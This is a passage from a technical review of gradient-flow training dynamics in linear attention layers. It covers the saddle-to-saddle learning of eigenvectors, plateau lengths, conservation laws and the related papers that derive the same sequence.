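If λ_c is larger than λ_d, the second ratio is above 1, while the first is below 1 because κ_d falls as the eigenvalue rises. Both equations can hold only if M_cd is zero, so M is diagonal. The condition GMᵀ = 0 then reduces to m_d(1 − κ_dλ_dm_d) = 0 for each d, so each m_d is either zero or 1/(λ_dκ_d). If the layer has at least D heads, its fixed points therefore compute exactly 2^D different functions. With H < D heads, M has rank at most H, so a fixed point can use at most H eigenvectors.

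The count of fixed points fails when eigenvalues coincide. If Λ is the identity, every direction is an eigenvector, and a head can learn any unit vector u by contributing uuᵀ/κ, so there are infinitely many fixed points between zero and the global minimum.

### Principal component regression at a fixed point

When S contains the first m eigenvectors, the layer predicts

```
ŷ_q = Σ_{d≤m} (βᵀe_d)(e_dᵀx_q) / (λ_d κ_d)
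```

As N grows, κ_d approaches 1 and β approaches Λw, so βᵀe_d approaches λ_d wᵀe_d. The eigenvalue cancels, and the prediction becomes

```
ŷ_q → wᵀ Σ_{d≤m} e_d e_dᵀ x_q
```

In this limit the layer performs exactly principal component regression with m components. For other subsets it performs the same regression with different components, such as the second and fourth. If training stops on the plateau near one of these points, the layer is left with the regression on those components. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* describes this as a practical risk, since a model that stays near a saddle too long may never learn the harder features.

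For finite prompts the match is approximate. The division by κ_d shrinks the prediction, as in the merged layer. The layer also relies on eigenvectors stored in its weights, whereas a statistician would compute them from the inputs in the prompt. Since β = Λ̂w, its component along e₁ is

```
βᵀe₁ = Σ_d (wᵀe_d)(e_dᵀ Λ̂ e₁)
```

In a short prompt, the inputs along different eigenvectors are correlated by chance, so the terms with d ≠ 1 are not zero. The components of the task vector along e₂, e₃ and e₄ therefore add error to the layer's estimate of the component along e₁. This would not happen if e₁ were an eigenvector of Λ̂.

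### The loss at each fixed point

The prediction error is wᵀ(I − Λ̂M)x_q. Squaring it and averaging over w, the query and the prompt gives

```
L = tr(Λ) − 2 tr(ΛMΛ) + tr( E(Λ̂²) M Λ Mᵀ )
```

When M has the eigenvectors of Λ, this becomes a sum with one term per direction:

```
L = Σ_d λ_d ( 1 − 2λ_d m_d + κ_d λ_d² m_d² )
```

An unlearned direction has m_d = 0 and contributes its full eigenvalue λ_d. A learned direction has m_d = 1/(λ_dκ_d) and contributes λ_d(1 − 1/κ_d). The loss at a fixed point is therefore

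```
L(S) = tr(Λ) − Σ_{d∈S} λ_d/κ_d
```

For long prompts, this approaches the error of principal component regression, which is the sum of the unlearned eigenvalues. The table gives the formula's values for the example, with eigenvectors added in order of eigenvalue.

| Components learned | Eigenvalue added | κ_d | Fraction of least-squares coefficient, 1/κ_d | Loss, N = 31 | Loss, unlimited context |
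|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.113 | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.140 | 0.877 | 0.377 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.194 | 0.838 | 0.210 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.355 | 0.738 | 0.136 | 0 |

The gap between the last two columns widens with each component because every learned direction leaves some error. These remaining errors are 0.041, 0.037, 0.032 and 0.026. They are much closer together than the eigenvalues because each equals (λ_d + tr(Λ))/(Nκ_d), and tr(Λ), which is the same for every direction, dominates the numerator. Learning the fourth component therefore lowers the loss by 0.074 instead of 0.1, a much larger relative shortfall than for the first component, which lowers it by 0.359 instead of 0.4.

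Zhang and colleagues trained a four-head layer with these settings from six random starts, and the plateaus in the loss matched the predicted values well. The match was similar when they trained on prompts of every length from 1 to 31 and replaced 1/N in κ_d by its average, 0.130. This change raises the five predicted losses to 1, 0.725, 0.533, 0.421 and 0.380.

The loss alone can be weak evidence of which eigenvectors the layer has learned. With N = 31, the loss is 0.567 if the layer has learned the first and fourth eigenvectors and 0.569 if it has learned the second and third. With unlimited context, both losses are exactly 0.5. The weights provide stronger evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the keys of the active heads lined up with the corresponding eigenvectors during each plateau.

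### Why the merged layer lacks these saddles

With D heads, the separate layer can compute every function the merged layer can. This is because the singular value decomposition of any D × D matrix M is a sum of at most D terms of the form s·abᵀ, and a separate head can supply one such term with v = s, k = a and q = b. The loss depends on the weights only through M, so the two layers also have the same lowest loss and the same best M. At that minimum, M is the matrix (Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹ from the previous section, so m_d = 1/(λ_dκ_d) for every d.

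The saddles differ because they depend on how the weights produce M. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) splits a network's loss into two maps, from weights to function and from function to loss. A fixed point is pure if the second map is also stationary there, over the functions the network can represent. It is spurious if it exists only because of how the weights represent the function. The paper focuses on linear networks, but the distinction applies to any smooth network. When the functions the network can represent form a convex set and the loss is convex on that set, every fixed point is either a global minimum or spurious.

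Both attention layers meet this condition when H ≥ D, because M can be any matrix and the loss is a convex quadratic in M. All the saddles in both layers are therefore spurious. To see where they come from, consider how M responds to a small change in the weights:

```
merged:    dM = Σᵢ ( dvᵢ Uᵢ + vᵢ dUᵢ )
separate:  dM = Σᵢ ( dvᵢ kᵢqᵢᵀ + vᵢ dkᵢ qᵢᵀ + vᵢ kᵢ dqᵢᵀ )
```

In the merged layer, dUᵢ is arbitrary, so a single nonzero value weight lets M move in any direction. If changing M can lower the loss, gradient flow will lower it. In the separate layer, if the active heads use only e₁, changing a key or a query can add terms such as e₂e₁ᵀ or e₁e₂ᵀ, but adding the useful term e₂e₂ᵀ requires changing both vectors at once. That term is missing from dM, so the gradient is zero even though a nearby M has lower loss.

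Trager and colleagues also give a test for saddles. A fixed point is a saddle if weights arbitrarily close to it compute the same function but have a nonzero gradient. With at least D heads, every fixed point that leaves an eigenvector e_d unlearned passes this test. If some head has vᵢ = 0, small changes to its key and query along e_d leave M unchanged but give vᵢ a nonzero gradient. If every head is active, there are more heads than learned eigenvectors, so the keys are linearly dependent. Adding small multiples of e_d to the queries, in proportions that cancel in M, then gives at least one key a nonzero gradient. The example therefore has no bad local minima, only the global minimum and 15 functions at which every fixed point is a saddle.

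### Leading and non-leading components

Some saddles are easier to leave than others. Suppose one head has learned e₂ and all the others are at zero. Tilting that head's key and query slightly toward e₁ lowers the loss in proportion to the square of the tilt. If the head has learned e₁ instead, tilting it toward e₂ raises the loss, because e₁ is the best choice for a layer with one head. The loss can then fall only if a head at zero grows along a new eigenvector, which is slow at first because that head's contribution, vkqᵀ, is a product of three tiny quantities.

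For any m, a layer with only m heads reaches its lowest loss by learning the m leading eigenvectors. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues on narrow and wide networks, this solution with extra heads set to zero is the saddle with m leading components in every wider layer.

The starting weights also affect which fixed points training visits. If one head starts with a small positive value weight and with key and query both equal to a small positive multiple of e₂, and every other head starts at zero, gradient flow keeps that head's key and query along e₂ and ends at the saddle where only e₂ is learned. Zhang and colleagues find that training from small random weights passes near only D + 1 of the 2^D functions, or five of the 16 in the example.

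## Separate key and query: how training moves from one saddle to the next

The five functions are the regressions on the first zero, one, two, three and four eigenvectors, and training reaches them in that order. Zhang and colleagues explain the order with an approximate calculation. They work out how the weights grow while they are still tiny and assume a simple form for them from then on, which reduces each transition between saddles to one equation for one number. They check the result against simulations. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the same order differently, by treating each head as a cubic kind of neuron.

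### Growth near zero

While all the weights are small, M is a sum of products of three small quantities, so G is almost exactly Λ². The flow equations for one head become

```
τ dv/dt = kᵀ Λ² q        τ dk/dt = v Λ² q        τ dq/dt = v Λ² k
```

The heads do not affect one another at this stage, and Λ² does not mix eigenvectors. Let k_d and q_d be the components of the key and the query along e_d. Their sum and difference follow

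```
τ d(k_d + q_d)/dt =  v λ_d² (k_d + q_d)
τ d(k_d − q_d)/dt = −v λ_d² (k_d − q_d)
```

If v is positive, the sum of the key and the query grows and their difference shrinks, so they become equal. If v is negative, the difference grows and they become opposite. Either way, the head's contribution vkqᵀ gains a positive multiple of e_d e_dᵀ, which lowers the loss.

The growth rate is proportional to λ_d², so both vectors turn toward e₁. The amount of turning depends on how much the head has grown. When the component along e₁ has grown by a factor F, the component along e_d has grown only by F^(λ_d²/λ₁²). Relative to e₁, it has shrunk by the factor

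```
F^−(1 − λ_d²/λ₁²)
```

If the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then by the time the first component has grown a hundredfold, the second component's size relative to the first has shrunk to 0.13 times its initial value. The corresponding factors are 0.03 for the third component and 0.01 for the fourth.

The same calculation applies at later saddles to the heads that are still small. Once the layer has learned the first m eigenvectors, G contains only the terms with d > m, so the small heads stop growing along the learned eigenvectors and grow fastest along e_{m+1}. The learned eigenvectors are therefore always the first m, for some m from 0 to D, and training passes near only D + 1 of the 2^D functions.

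The other fixed points still exist, but a random start rarely leads to them. Suppose a head starts with a component of 0.01 along e₂ and a smaller one along e₁. While the head grows to its full size along e₂, the ratio of its e₁ component to its e₂ component increases by a factor of about 47. The head can therefore learn e₂ first only if its e₁ component starts below about 2 percent of its e₂ component. If the e₂ component starts at 0.0001, the limit is about 0.06 percent.

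### A conservation law for each head

Multiplying each flow equation by the weight that it describes gives the same right-hand side three times:

```
τ v dv/dt  =  τ kᵀ dk/dt  =  τ qᵀ dq/dt  =  v kᵀ G q
```

So ‖k‖² − ‖q‖² and ‖k‖² − v² stay constant throughout training. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any loss function, not only squared error. It holds because making any one of v, k and q 1 percent larger makes the head's output, v(βᵀk)(qᵀx_q), 1 percent larger.

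With small initialization, the two constants are close to zero, so the three norms are nearly equal once the head has grown. If v starts at 0.01 and ‖k‖ at 0.005, they differ by only about 0.00003 when v reaches 1.31. During the plateau, however, the norms can differ by a factor of two, which affects how long it lasts.

With separate key and query, the conservation law links only the weights within each head, so different heads can learn different eigenvectors. In the merged layer, it links every pair of heads and makes them parallel.

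Each saddle can be reached with many different weight settings, and the law also narrows down which of them training will reach. When one balanced head has learned e₁, as in the earlier example, the squares of its weights add up to 5.1. Doubling the key and halving the query would raise this sum to 9.0. Using two equal balanced heads to learn e₁ would raise it to 6.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that one balanced head per learned eigenvector gives the smallest possible sum at each of these saddles.

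### One equation for one growing head

These observations suggest an ansatz, an assumed form for the solution. During the plateau with m learned eigenvectors and the drop that follows, Zhang and colleagues take the weights to be

```
heads 1 to m:    k = q = v e_i ,         v = (λ_i κ_i)^(−1/3)
head m + 1:      k = q = v(t) e_{m+1}
other heads:     k = q = 0 ,             v = 0
```

The numbering of the heads is arbitrary, and flipping the signs of any two of v, k and q in a head changes nothing. Only v(t) moves. Let λ stand for λ_{m+1}, the eigenvalue that the layer is about to learn, and κ for κ_{m+1}. The growing head contributes v³ to the coefficient of M along its eigenvector, and the flow equations reduce to

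```
τ dv/dt = λ² v² − λ³ κ v⁵
```

The equations for the key and the query reduce to the same one, so the ansatz is consistent. The first term on the right drives the growth. The second stops it when v³ reaches 1/(λκ), which is the coefficient at the next saddle.

Integrating the equation gives t as a function of v, but v has no simple formula in terms of t. For λ = 0.4, N = 31 and a starting value of 0.01, v is only 0.05 after 500τ. The head's contribution v³ is then 0.0001, compared with a target of 2.25. It reaches a tenth of the target at 615τ, half at 621τ and nine tenths at 625τ. The loss doesn't visibly change for almost all of this time.

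### Why one head wins

The ansatz assumes that one head grows while the others stay near zero. The v² term makes this happen. For small v the solution is

```
1/v(t) = 1/v(0) − λ² t/τ
```

The reciprocals of all the small value weights fall at the same rate, so the differences between them stay fixed. For example, if two heads aligned with e₁ start with value weights of 0.010 and 0.008, their reciprocals are 100 and 125. When the first weight reaches 1, the reciprocal of the second is 26, so the second weight is 0.038. The ratio of the two weights has risen from 1.25 to 26. If both had started ten times smaller, the second would be 0.004 at that point.

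The ratio would have stayed at 1.25 under exponential growth, which governs the merged layer near zero. Merged heads therefore grow together and keep their relative sizes, while separate heads grow one at a time. Once the first separate head has learned e₁, the corresponding term disappears from G, which then no longer drives the other heads in that direction.

In their later paper on many architectures, Zhang and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" process and derive a general version. This version covers units whose output is one weight times a quadratic function of the others, as in an attention head, where the quadratic function is the product of key and query. If the weights start out random with a small scale ε, then with probability one, one unit reaches size one while all the others are still of order ε. The result applies to the simplified equations near zero, where the growing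 output has not yet changed the error.

### How long a plateau lasts

At the end of a plateau, 1/v is negligible compared with its starting value. The plateau therefore lasts about

```
t_plateau ≈ τ / (λ² v_start)
```

where v_start is the value weight of the next head to grow, measured at the start of that plateau. The next table applies the formula to the running example, with v_start = 0.01 each time and N = 31. The last column follows from the full scalar equation and gives the time in which the head's contribution rises from 10 to 90 percent of its target.

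| Eigenvalue | Plateau | Ratio to the first plateau | Final value weight | Duration of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625τ | 1 | 1.31 | 10τ |
| 0.3 | 1,111τ | 1.78 | 1.43 | 16τ |
| 0.2 | 2,500τ | 4 | 1.61 | 31τ |
| 0.1 | 10,000τ | 16 | 1.95 | 103τ |

The rise along a direction with variance λ lasts (λ₁/λ)² times as long as the rise along the first direction, which has variance λ₁, so the direction with a quarter of the first's variance takes sixteen times as long. As in the two-weight model, this duration does not depend on the starting weights.

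### Why real plateaus deviate from these ratios

The ratios assume the same v_start at every plateau, but heads learned later also grow during earlier plateaus. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) solves a case where this effect is easy to calculate. Each head starts exactly aligned with its own eigenvector and follows its own copy of the scalar equation from time zero.

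If all four heads start at 0.01, the times in the table are the times of the drops, counted from the start of training. The plateaus before the drops last 625τ, 486τ, 1,389τ and 7,500τ, in the ratio 1 : 0.78 : 2.2 : 12. The second plateau is shorter than the first because the second head has already grown to 0.023 by the first drop. For a head of that size, the formula gives a plateau of τ/(0.09 × 0.023), or about 486τ.

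Random starting weights cause further deviations. A head's key and query usually have components along every eigenvector, so their components along e₁ can be much smaller than v. If v starts at 0.01 and the key and query each start with a third of that along e₁, the conservation law and the small-weight equations give a wait of about 1,170τ instead of 625τ. The head that will learn e₂ may also have grown mostly along e₁ during the first plateau. By the first drop, its value weight has grown, but its components along e₂ may still be small.

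The later drops vary more from one random start to the next. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to v_start, which depends on the random initialization and on all earlier training. By the formula, if v_start is 10 percent lower, the plateau is 11 percent longer, which adds 69τ for the first eigenvector in the table and 1,111τ for the fourth. For the merged layer, whose plateau depends on the logarithm of the starting size, the same change adds about 0.6τ to a plateau of 24.5τ.

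Two other effects probably increase the spread. The time of a late drop includes the variation in all the earlier plateaus. Also, the fastest head learns the first eigenvector, and if there are only as many heads as eigenvectors, the last one must be learned by the only head left, which may have started with unusually small or badly aligned weights.

### Escape times for one, two and three factors

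The plateaus of the merged and separate layers differ so much because their heads multiply different numbers of trained quantities. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, illustrate the effect with a chain of r equal weights whose product must match a target. Near zero, each weight w obeys

```
dw/dt = c w^(r−1)
```

where c is a constant that measures the strength of the signal. With one factor, the right side is constant and there is no saddle at zero. With two it is proportional to w and with three to w², which gives the escape times of order ln(1/w_start) and 1/w_start that Jacot and colleagues found in deep linear networks. For c = 1, these are the times in which w reaches 0.1:

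| Starting size | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 4.6 | 990 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 6.9 | 9,990 |

The attention layers follow the same pattern. With the four eigenvalues of the example and a single head starting at size 0.01, the formulas give plateaus of 24.5τ for merged key and query and 625τ for separate ones. Reducing the starting size to 0.0001 lengthens them to 49τ and 62,500τ. A merged layer with a fixed value matrix is the one-factor case.

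Rawal and DeWeese prove the same scaling for the first escape of deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. In their theorem, the scaling depends on the number of layers that start small, not the total number of layers. They fitted one constant for each number of small layers, from one to six, at the smallest starting scale. The resulting formulas closely predicted the escape times at the other scales.

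The theorem covers fully connected networks, but counting the small factors works for an attention head too. If a head's value weight starts at 1 and only its key and query start at 0.01, two small factors remain. The flow equations then give a wait of roughly 30τ along e₁.

A third factor lengthens the plateaus but does not by itself produce a series of them. Rawal and DeWeese find that a deep network with a single output learns all the components of the target together as it leaves the saddle at zero, in proportions fixed in advance. In the attention layer with separate rank-one keys and queries, each head can supply only one term of M, so learning four eigenvectors takes four heads, each of which has to escape from zero.

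### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues checked the predicted plateau losses in six runs, which also test the account of how training moves from one saddle to the next. In every run the loss fell in four drops. The later plateaus generally lasted longer, and the times of the later drops were more spread out.

For one of the runs, they also compared each head's value weight with a numerical solution of the scalar equation, and the curves agreed closely. The value weights rose one after another, each during a drop in the loss, and heads whose value weights had already risen barely changed. The keys aligned with the eigenvectors in the predicted order, one more at each drop.

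The agreement between the value weights is more informative about the shape of each rise than about its timing, because the scalar equation takes as input a head's value weight at the start of its plateau, and the theory gives no formula for computing that weight from the random initial weights. The theory can therefore explain the course of a run, but it cannot predict from the initialization alone when the third or fourth drop will occur.

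### Which steps are proved

The conservation law holds exactly for gradient flow from any starting weights, but only approximately for gradient descent with finite steps. The scalar equation is also exact if the starting weights satisfy the ansatz, because gradient flow then keeps them in that form. How close training from random weights comes to that form is an open question.

Dragutinović and colleagues make the calculation rigorous by assuming the alignment. They use as many heads as there are eigenvectors, start each head along a different eigenvector, and set v, ‖k‖ and ‖q‖ equal within each head. The directions then never interact, and head d learns its eigenvector in a time proportional to 1/(λ_d² v_d(0)). They suggest that the assumption may be unnecessary, because small random weights align with the eigenvectors anyway.

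But the assumption removes the competition between directions inside a head, and that competition is why the layer learns eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue. Suppose the head on e₁ starts at 0.01 and the head on e₂ at 0.02. The theorem's formula gives times of 625τ for e₁ and 556τ for e₂, so the layer learns e₂ first and visits a saddle outside the usual sequence. With random weights, the second head would normally have some component along e₁, which would grow faster than its other components. The theorem proves that the stages are separated in time, but we still need the approximate alignment argument to explain why the largest eigenvalue comes first.

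The analysis of how training moves from one saddle to the next is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues extend their account of the first transition to later ones by induction, but they do not bound the errors left by each transition. A head that is not yet active may have components along eigenvectors that the layer has already learned, and an active head may be slightly misaligned. In the later paper, they describe their arguments about the path between saddles as heuristic. The theory of deep linear networks has a similar gap after the first saddle.

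### Where the ansatz should fail

Close eigenvalues weaken the alignment. With eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.3, hundredfold growth of the first component reduces the relative size of the second to 13 percent of its starting value. If the second eigenvalue is 0.35, 34 percent remains, and if it is 0.39, 80 percent remains. A smaller initialization allows more growth, but the alignment improves slowly. Even after growth by a factor of 10,000, 12 percent remains for 0.35 and 63 percent for 0.39. For two-layer linear networks, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the leftover component with the same kind of exponent, with singular values in place of λ_d².

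A head that grows in a mixed direction can still align with a single eigenvector afterwards. Linearizing the flow around the saddle where one head has learned e₁ shows that, for long prompts, a small tilt toward e₂ decays. The slowest-decaying component of the tilt shrinks by a factor of e in about 54τ for eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.3, and in about 380τ for 0.4 and 0.39. These times do not depend on the initialization, but the length of the next plateau is proportional to 1/v_start. If v_start is small enough, the plateau therefore lasts long enough for the head to align, even if it was misaligned during the drop.

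If two eigenvalues are equal, there is no preferred direction between them and the tilt does not decay. Plateaus can still occur because the heads differ in their starting weights. In simulations with two pairs of equal eigenvalues, Zhang and colleagues saw plateaus within a pair for some random starts but not for others.

Large starting weights cause a different failure, in which the stages overlap. In the case with aligned heads, the first two drops are 4.86τ/v_start apart. At v_start = 0.01 this is 486τ, far longer than either drop. At v_start = 0.3 it is 16τ, about the duration of the second drop. The second head is then already rising while the first approaches its target, so the layer no longer stays near the saddle between the two drops.

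## Other derivations of the same sequence

The one-head ansatz is an assumed form of the solution, justified by simulations. Other researchers have found the same order of learning by different methods. *Alternating Gradient Flows* replaces gradient flow with a two-step algorithm and follows that algorithm from saddle to saddle. Zhang and colleagues, in their later paper on many architectures, derive the saddles and the paths between them from the fact that a layer is a sum of interchangeable units. Mainali and Teixeira solve the case of a layer with merged key and query and vector labels.

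### Dormant and active heads

*Alternating Gradient Flows* divides the heads of a layer with separate rank-one keys and queries into dormant heads, whose weights are near zero, and active heads, which have already grown. Near a saddle the dormant heads add almost nothing to the prediction, so each of them responds only to the error that the active heads leave. The utility of a dormant head is the average product of its output and that error. In the notation of the earlier sections, with S the set of learned eigenvectors,

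```
U = v kᵀ G q ,      G = Σ_{d∉S} λ_d² e_d e_dᵀ
```

(The paper sums over the prompt instead of averaging, so its formulas have an extra factor N.) The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Each dormant head turns toward directions of higher utility and grows at a rate set by its utility. The step ends when the combined norm of one head's weights reaches 1.
2. That head becomes active. The active heads then follow the gradient flow of the loss until they stop moving, and the error they leave defines the utility for the next round.

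The order of learning follows from the first step. Among heads with v² + ‖k‖² + ‖q‖² = 1, the best has v = 1/√3 and k = q = e/√3, where e is the strongest eigenvector not yet learned. If its eigenvalue is λ, the best utility is

```
U* = λ² / (3√3)
```

For the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.031, 0.017, 0.0077 and 0.0019. The paper proves that the utility has no other local maxima, apart from sign flips that leave the head's output unchanged. A head that points along a weaker eigenvector is therefore at a saddle of the utility, and even a small component along e will grow.

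The second step gives the size of each drop in the loss. Because the eigenvectors are orthogonal, the loss splits into one term per active head. The new head grows until its coefficient is 1/(λκ), and the already active heads do not change. The loss levels match those of the fixed points in the earlier table, up to a factor of one half in the definition of the loss.

### When the next head activates

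The timing depends on the norm s of a dormant head's weights. If Ū is the utility of the head after rescaling its weights to norm 1, then

```
τ ds/dt = 3 s² Ū
```

so 1/s falls at the rate 3Ū/τ. No head can have a utility above U*, which puts a lower bound on the wait:

```
t_wait ≳ √3 τ / (λ² s_max)
```

Here s_max is the largest norm among the dormant heads at the previous jump. If a head is balanced and already points along e, then s = √3 v and the bound becomes τ/(λ²v), which is the plateau formula from the previous section.

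A misaligned head takes longer. In the earlier example where v starts at 0.01 and the key and query start at a third of that, the bound is about 980τ and the actual wait is about 1,170τ.

Starting with smaller weights does not make the bound more accurate. A head that starts ten times smaller takes ten times as long to turn through the same directions, but its plateau is also ten times longer, so it spends the same share of the plateau turning. In ordinary two-layer linear networks, by contrast, turning takes a fixed time while the plateau grows with the logarithm of 1/(initial size), so alignment is effectively instantaneous in the limit of small initial weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* shows that this holds only when a unit multiplies two small weights, but an attention head with separate key and query multiplies three.

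Running the algorithm numerically avoids the bound. The computer tracks the size and direction of every dormant head and carries both into the next round. This gives the starting size of each new head, which had to come from the simulation when using the scalar equation.

The paper tests these predictions by training a linear transformer on the regression task and tracking the singular values of M, which rise one after another. It reports an excellent match with both the predicted levels and the numerical run. Some of the agreement with the original attention analysis by Zhang, Singh and colleagues is expected because both approaches use the same approximate equations for small heads. The numerical run is the stronger test because it does not assume that the next head is already aligned.

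### Where the algorithm provably matches gradient flow

The derivation for attention uses induction within the algorithm. If the first m heads have learned the first m eigenvectors, the next head learns the next one. This assumes that each new head's weights have stopped changing direction by the time the head activates. There is no proof that gradient flow in an attention layer approaches the algorithm as the initial weights are made smaller.

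*Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that, for diagonal linear networks in the limit of vanishing initialization, its algorithm visits the same saddles at the same rescaled times as the explicit algorithm that earlier work had proved to be the limit of gradient flow. In these networks, each regression coefficient is the product of its own two weights, and active coefficients can also return to zero and later grow again with the opposite sign. In the attention layer, nothing drives an active head back to zero, because each one sits at the minimum of its own term in the loss.

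For fully connected two-layer linear networks, the claim is a conjecture except when the input covariance shares eigenvectors with a matrix built from the input-output correlations, where it holds. Without shared eigenvectors, learning one mode changes the singular vectors of the remaining error, and the paper doesn't prove that the dormant directions keep their order from one round to the next. Convergence for two-layer networks in general is an open problem.

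The same algorithm also describes learning that doesn't involve principal components. In modular addition, a network adds two whole numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A two-layer network with a quadratic nonlinearity learns this task one Fourier frequency at a time. In an experiment with p = 20 and an encoding made of three cosine waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the frequencies in decreasing order of coefficient. The proof uses a simplified version of the algorithm in which a group of neurons activates together at each frequency.

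Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend this result to products of several elements of any finite group, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. They prove that two-layer networks learn the group's irreducible representations, which generalize Fourier frequencies, one at a time. For products of k elements, they give each neuron a learning rate proportional to its norm raised to the power 1 − k, so neurons with smaller norms take larger steps. With this rate, the equations for dormant neurons give exponential growth and effectively instantaneous alignment. The theorem therefore avoids the slow alignment that complicates the attention case, but it applies only to this modified flow.

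### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The framework of Zhang and colleagues starts from the architecture instead of the data. It writes a layer as a sum of units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads:

```
output = Σᵢ φ(input; uᵢ) vᵢ
```

A function is simple if a network can express it with few units. Simple functions are low-rank maps in a linear network, functions with few kinks in a ReLU network, and functions that need few heads in an attention layer.

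Their theorem on fixed points is constructive. Take a narrow network at a fixed point and add a unit in a way that leaves the function unchanged and gives the new weights no gradient. Two constructions work for heads with separate key and query:

- Add a head with v, k and q all equal to zero. Its output is zero, and the gradient of each weight vanishes because it contains the other two as factors.
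- Copy the key and query of an existing head and divide its value weight between the two copies. Each gradient in the wider layer is then a multiple of a gradient in the narrow layer, which was zero.

Repeating the construction embeds the narrow network in a layer of any width, and the construction can be applied to several layers of a deep network at once. The theorem alone does not determine whether the resulting fixed points are saddles or local minima. For the attention layer, the test of Trager and colleagues showed that they are saddles.

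Training from small weights visits only the fixed points where all unused heads have zero weights. Suppose one head has learned e₁ with v = ‖k‖ = 1.31. Splitting its value weight equally between two copies would give each v = 0.655 and ‖k‖ = 1.31, so ‖k‖² − v² would be 1.29 in each. Training conserves this quantity, so it stays near zero in a head that started with small weights.

### Paths between the saddles

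An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. If two of four heads are exactly zero, they stay at zero, and the layer trains as if it had two heads. The layer also trains as if it had fewer heads when two heads have identical weights, because they receive identical gradients and stay identical.

These manifolds connect the saddles. At the saddle where one head has learned e₁, a small perturbation can move a second head away from zero in a direction that lowers the loss. The remaining heads stay at zero, so the flow then ends at a fixed point of the two-head layer. The scalar equation of the previous section describes one such path, along which the second head's key and query point exactly along e₂.

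Random initialization puts the weights near such a manifold but not exactly on it. Training follows the path only if the dormant heads leave zero one at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a separate argument about growth rates, which is the heuristic part of their account.

Staying near the path also requires the manifold to exist. In a two-layer tanh network, neurons with small weights behave almost linearly and all turn toward the same direction. But proportional weights do not stay proportional once tanh begins to saturate, so there is no manifold to lead the network to a saddle with one effective neuron. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Early alignment alone is therefore not enough to infer the full sequence.

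### Stages caused by data and stages caused by initialization

In a two-layer linear network, all units grow exponentially, and in each the component along the strongest mode grows fastest. If two modes have strengths s₁ > s₂ and the weights start at size ε, the component along the second mode is still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first reaches order one. With strengths 1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.001, that component is about 0.03. With equal strengths the exponent is zero, so both modes grow together and the plateau between them disappears. The data cause these stages, and the weight matrices have low rank even though every unit may be active.

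In attention with separate keys and queries, the heads grow at different times through the rich-get-richer process described in the previous section. Differences in the initialization cause these stages. The weights are sparse, with a few large heads and the rest near zero.

The proposition behind this claim concerns units that are quadratic in a vector u and requires a data matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Attention meets this requirement when u is the key and query stacked together. The matrix has eigenvalues λ_d²/2 and −λ_d²/2, with eigenvectors k = q and k = −q along e_d. These eigenvectors correspond to the sum and difference of key and query in the previous section.

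In linear attention, the data's eigenvalues determine which direction a head grows in and how long it takes to start growing, but differences between eigenvalues do not separate one head from another. This can be tested by making all the eigenvalues equal. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that equal mode strengths removed every plateau of the linear network except the initial one, while linear attention kept its plateaus, though they were shorter.

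Counting factors does not show which mechanism operates. A linear network with three weight matrices also multiplies three small quantities, and its first plateau also grows like 1/ε. But its hidden units share the first matrix, and each unit of the second hidden layer is linear in its own incoming weights, whereas an attention head shares none of its three factors with other heads. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the mechanism depends on a unit's degree in its own weights, so the linear network should separate directions, as earlier studies found.

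Rawal and DeWeese describe this framework as complementary to *Alternating Gradient Flows*. That paper's algorithm gives the transition times and loss levels, while the framework explains why the saddles exist and what connects them. Both describe the same mechanism for attention, in which dormant heads grow independently and one outgrows the others. Neither fills the gap in the proof after the first transition.

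### A layer with vector labels

Mainali and Teixeira study one merged head with vector labels y = Wx, where the matrix W defines the task. They draw P task matrices before training and generate fresh inputs each time a task appears. Because they assume shared eigenvectors, each e_d has one weight p_d from the value matrix and one weight q_d from the key-query matrix (a number here, not a query vector). With learning rate η, the equations are

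```
τ_d dp_d/dt = q_d (1 − λ_d κ_d p_d q_d)
τ_d dq_d/dt = p_d (1 − λ_d κ_d p_d q_d)

τ_d = 1/(η P λ_d²)
```

The product a_d = p_d q_d determines the prediction. If p_d and q_d start equal, a_d follows a sigmoid that ends at 1/(λ_dκ_d), the same final value as in the separate layer.

The difference p_d² − q_d² stays constant for each eigenvector, so learning one direction does not help another to leave zero. In the separate layer, the conservation law applies to each head instead.

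The word "exact" in the paper's title refers to the solution of these equations. The equations describe stochastic gradient descent averaged over tasks and inputs, with steps small enough to treat time as continuous, so they omit random fluctuations. The derivation also neglects the query's contribution to the covariance of the prompt and assumes that this covariance has the eigenvectors of Λ, which is only approximately true for a finite prompt. In simulations, the weights and the loss still followed the formulas closely. The blocks that the theory sets to zero also shrank toward zero when they started at small nonzero values, a case that the symmetry argument in the background section does not settle.

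### Plateaus or merely different speeds

Mainali and Teixeira use "staged learning" to mean a separation of time scales. Learning at different speeds does not guarantee plateaus, because a slow direction can begin to rise before a fast one has finished. The solution shows when the two overlap. In the table, the prompts have 31 pairs, all products a_d start at the same value, and the unit of time is 1/(ηP).

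| Eigenvalue | Halfway time, start at 10⁻⁶ | Halfway time, start at 0.01 | Rise from 10% to 90% |
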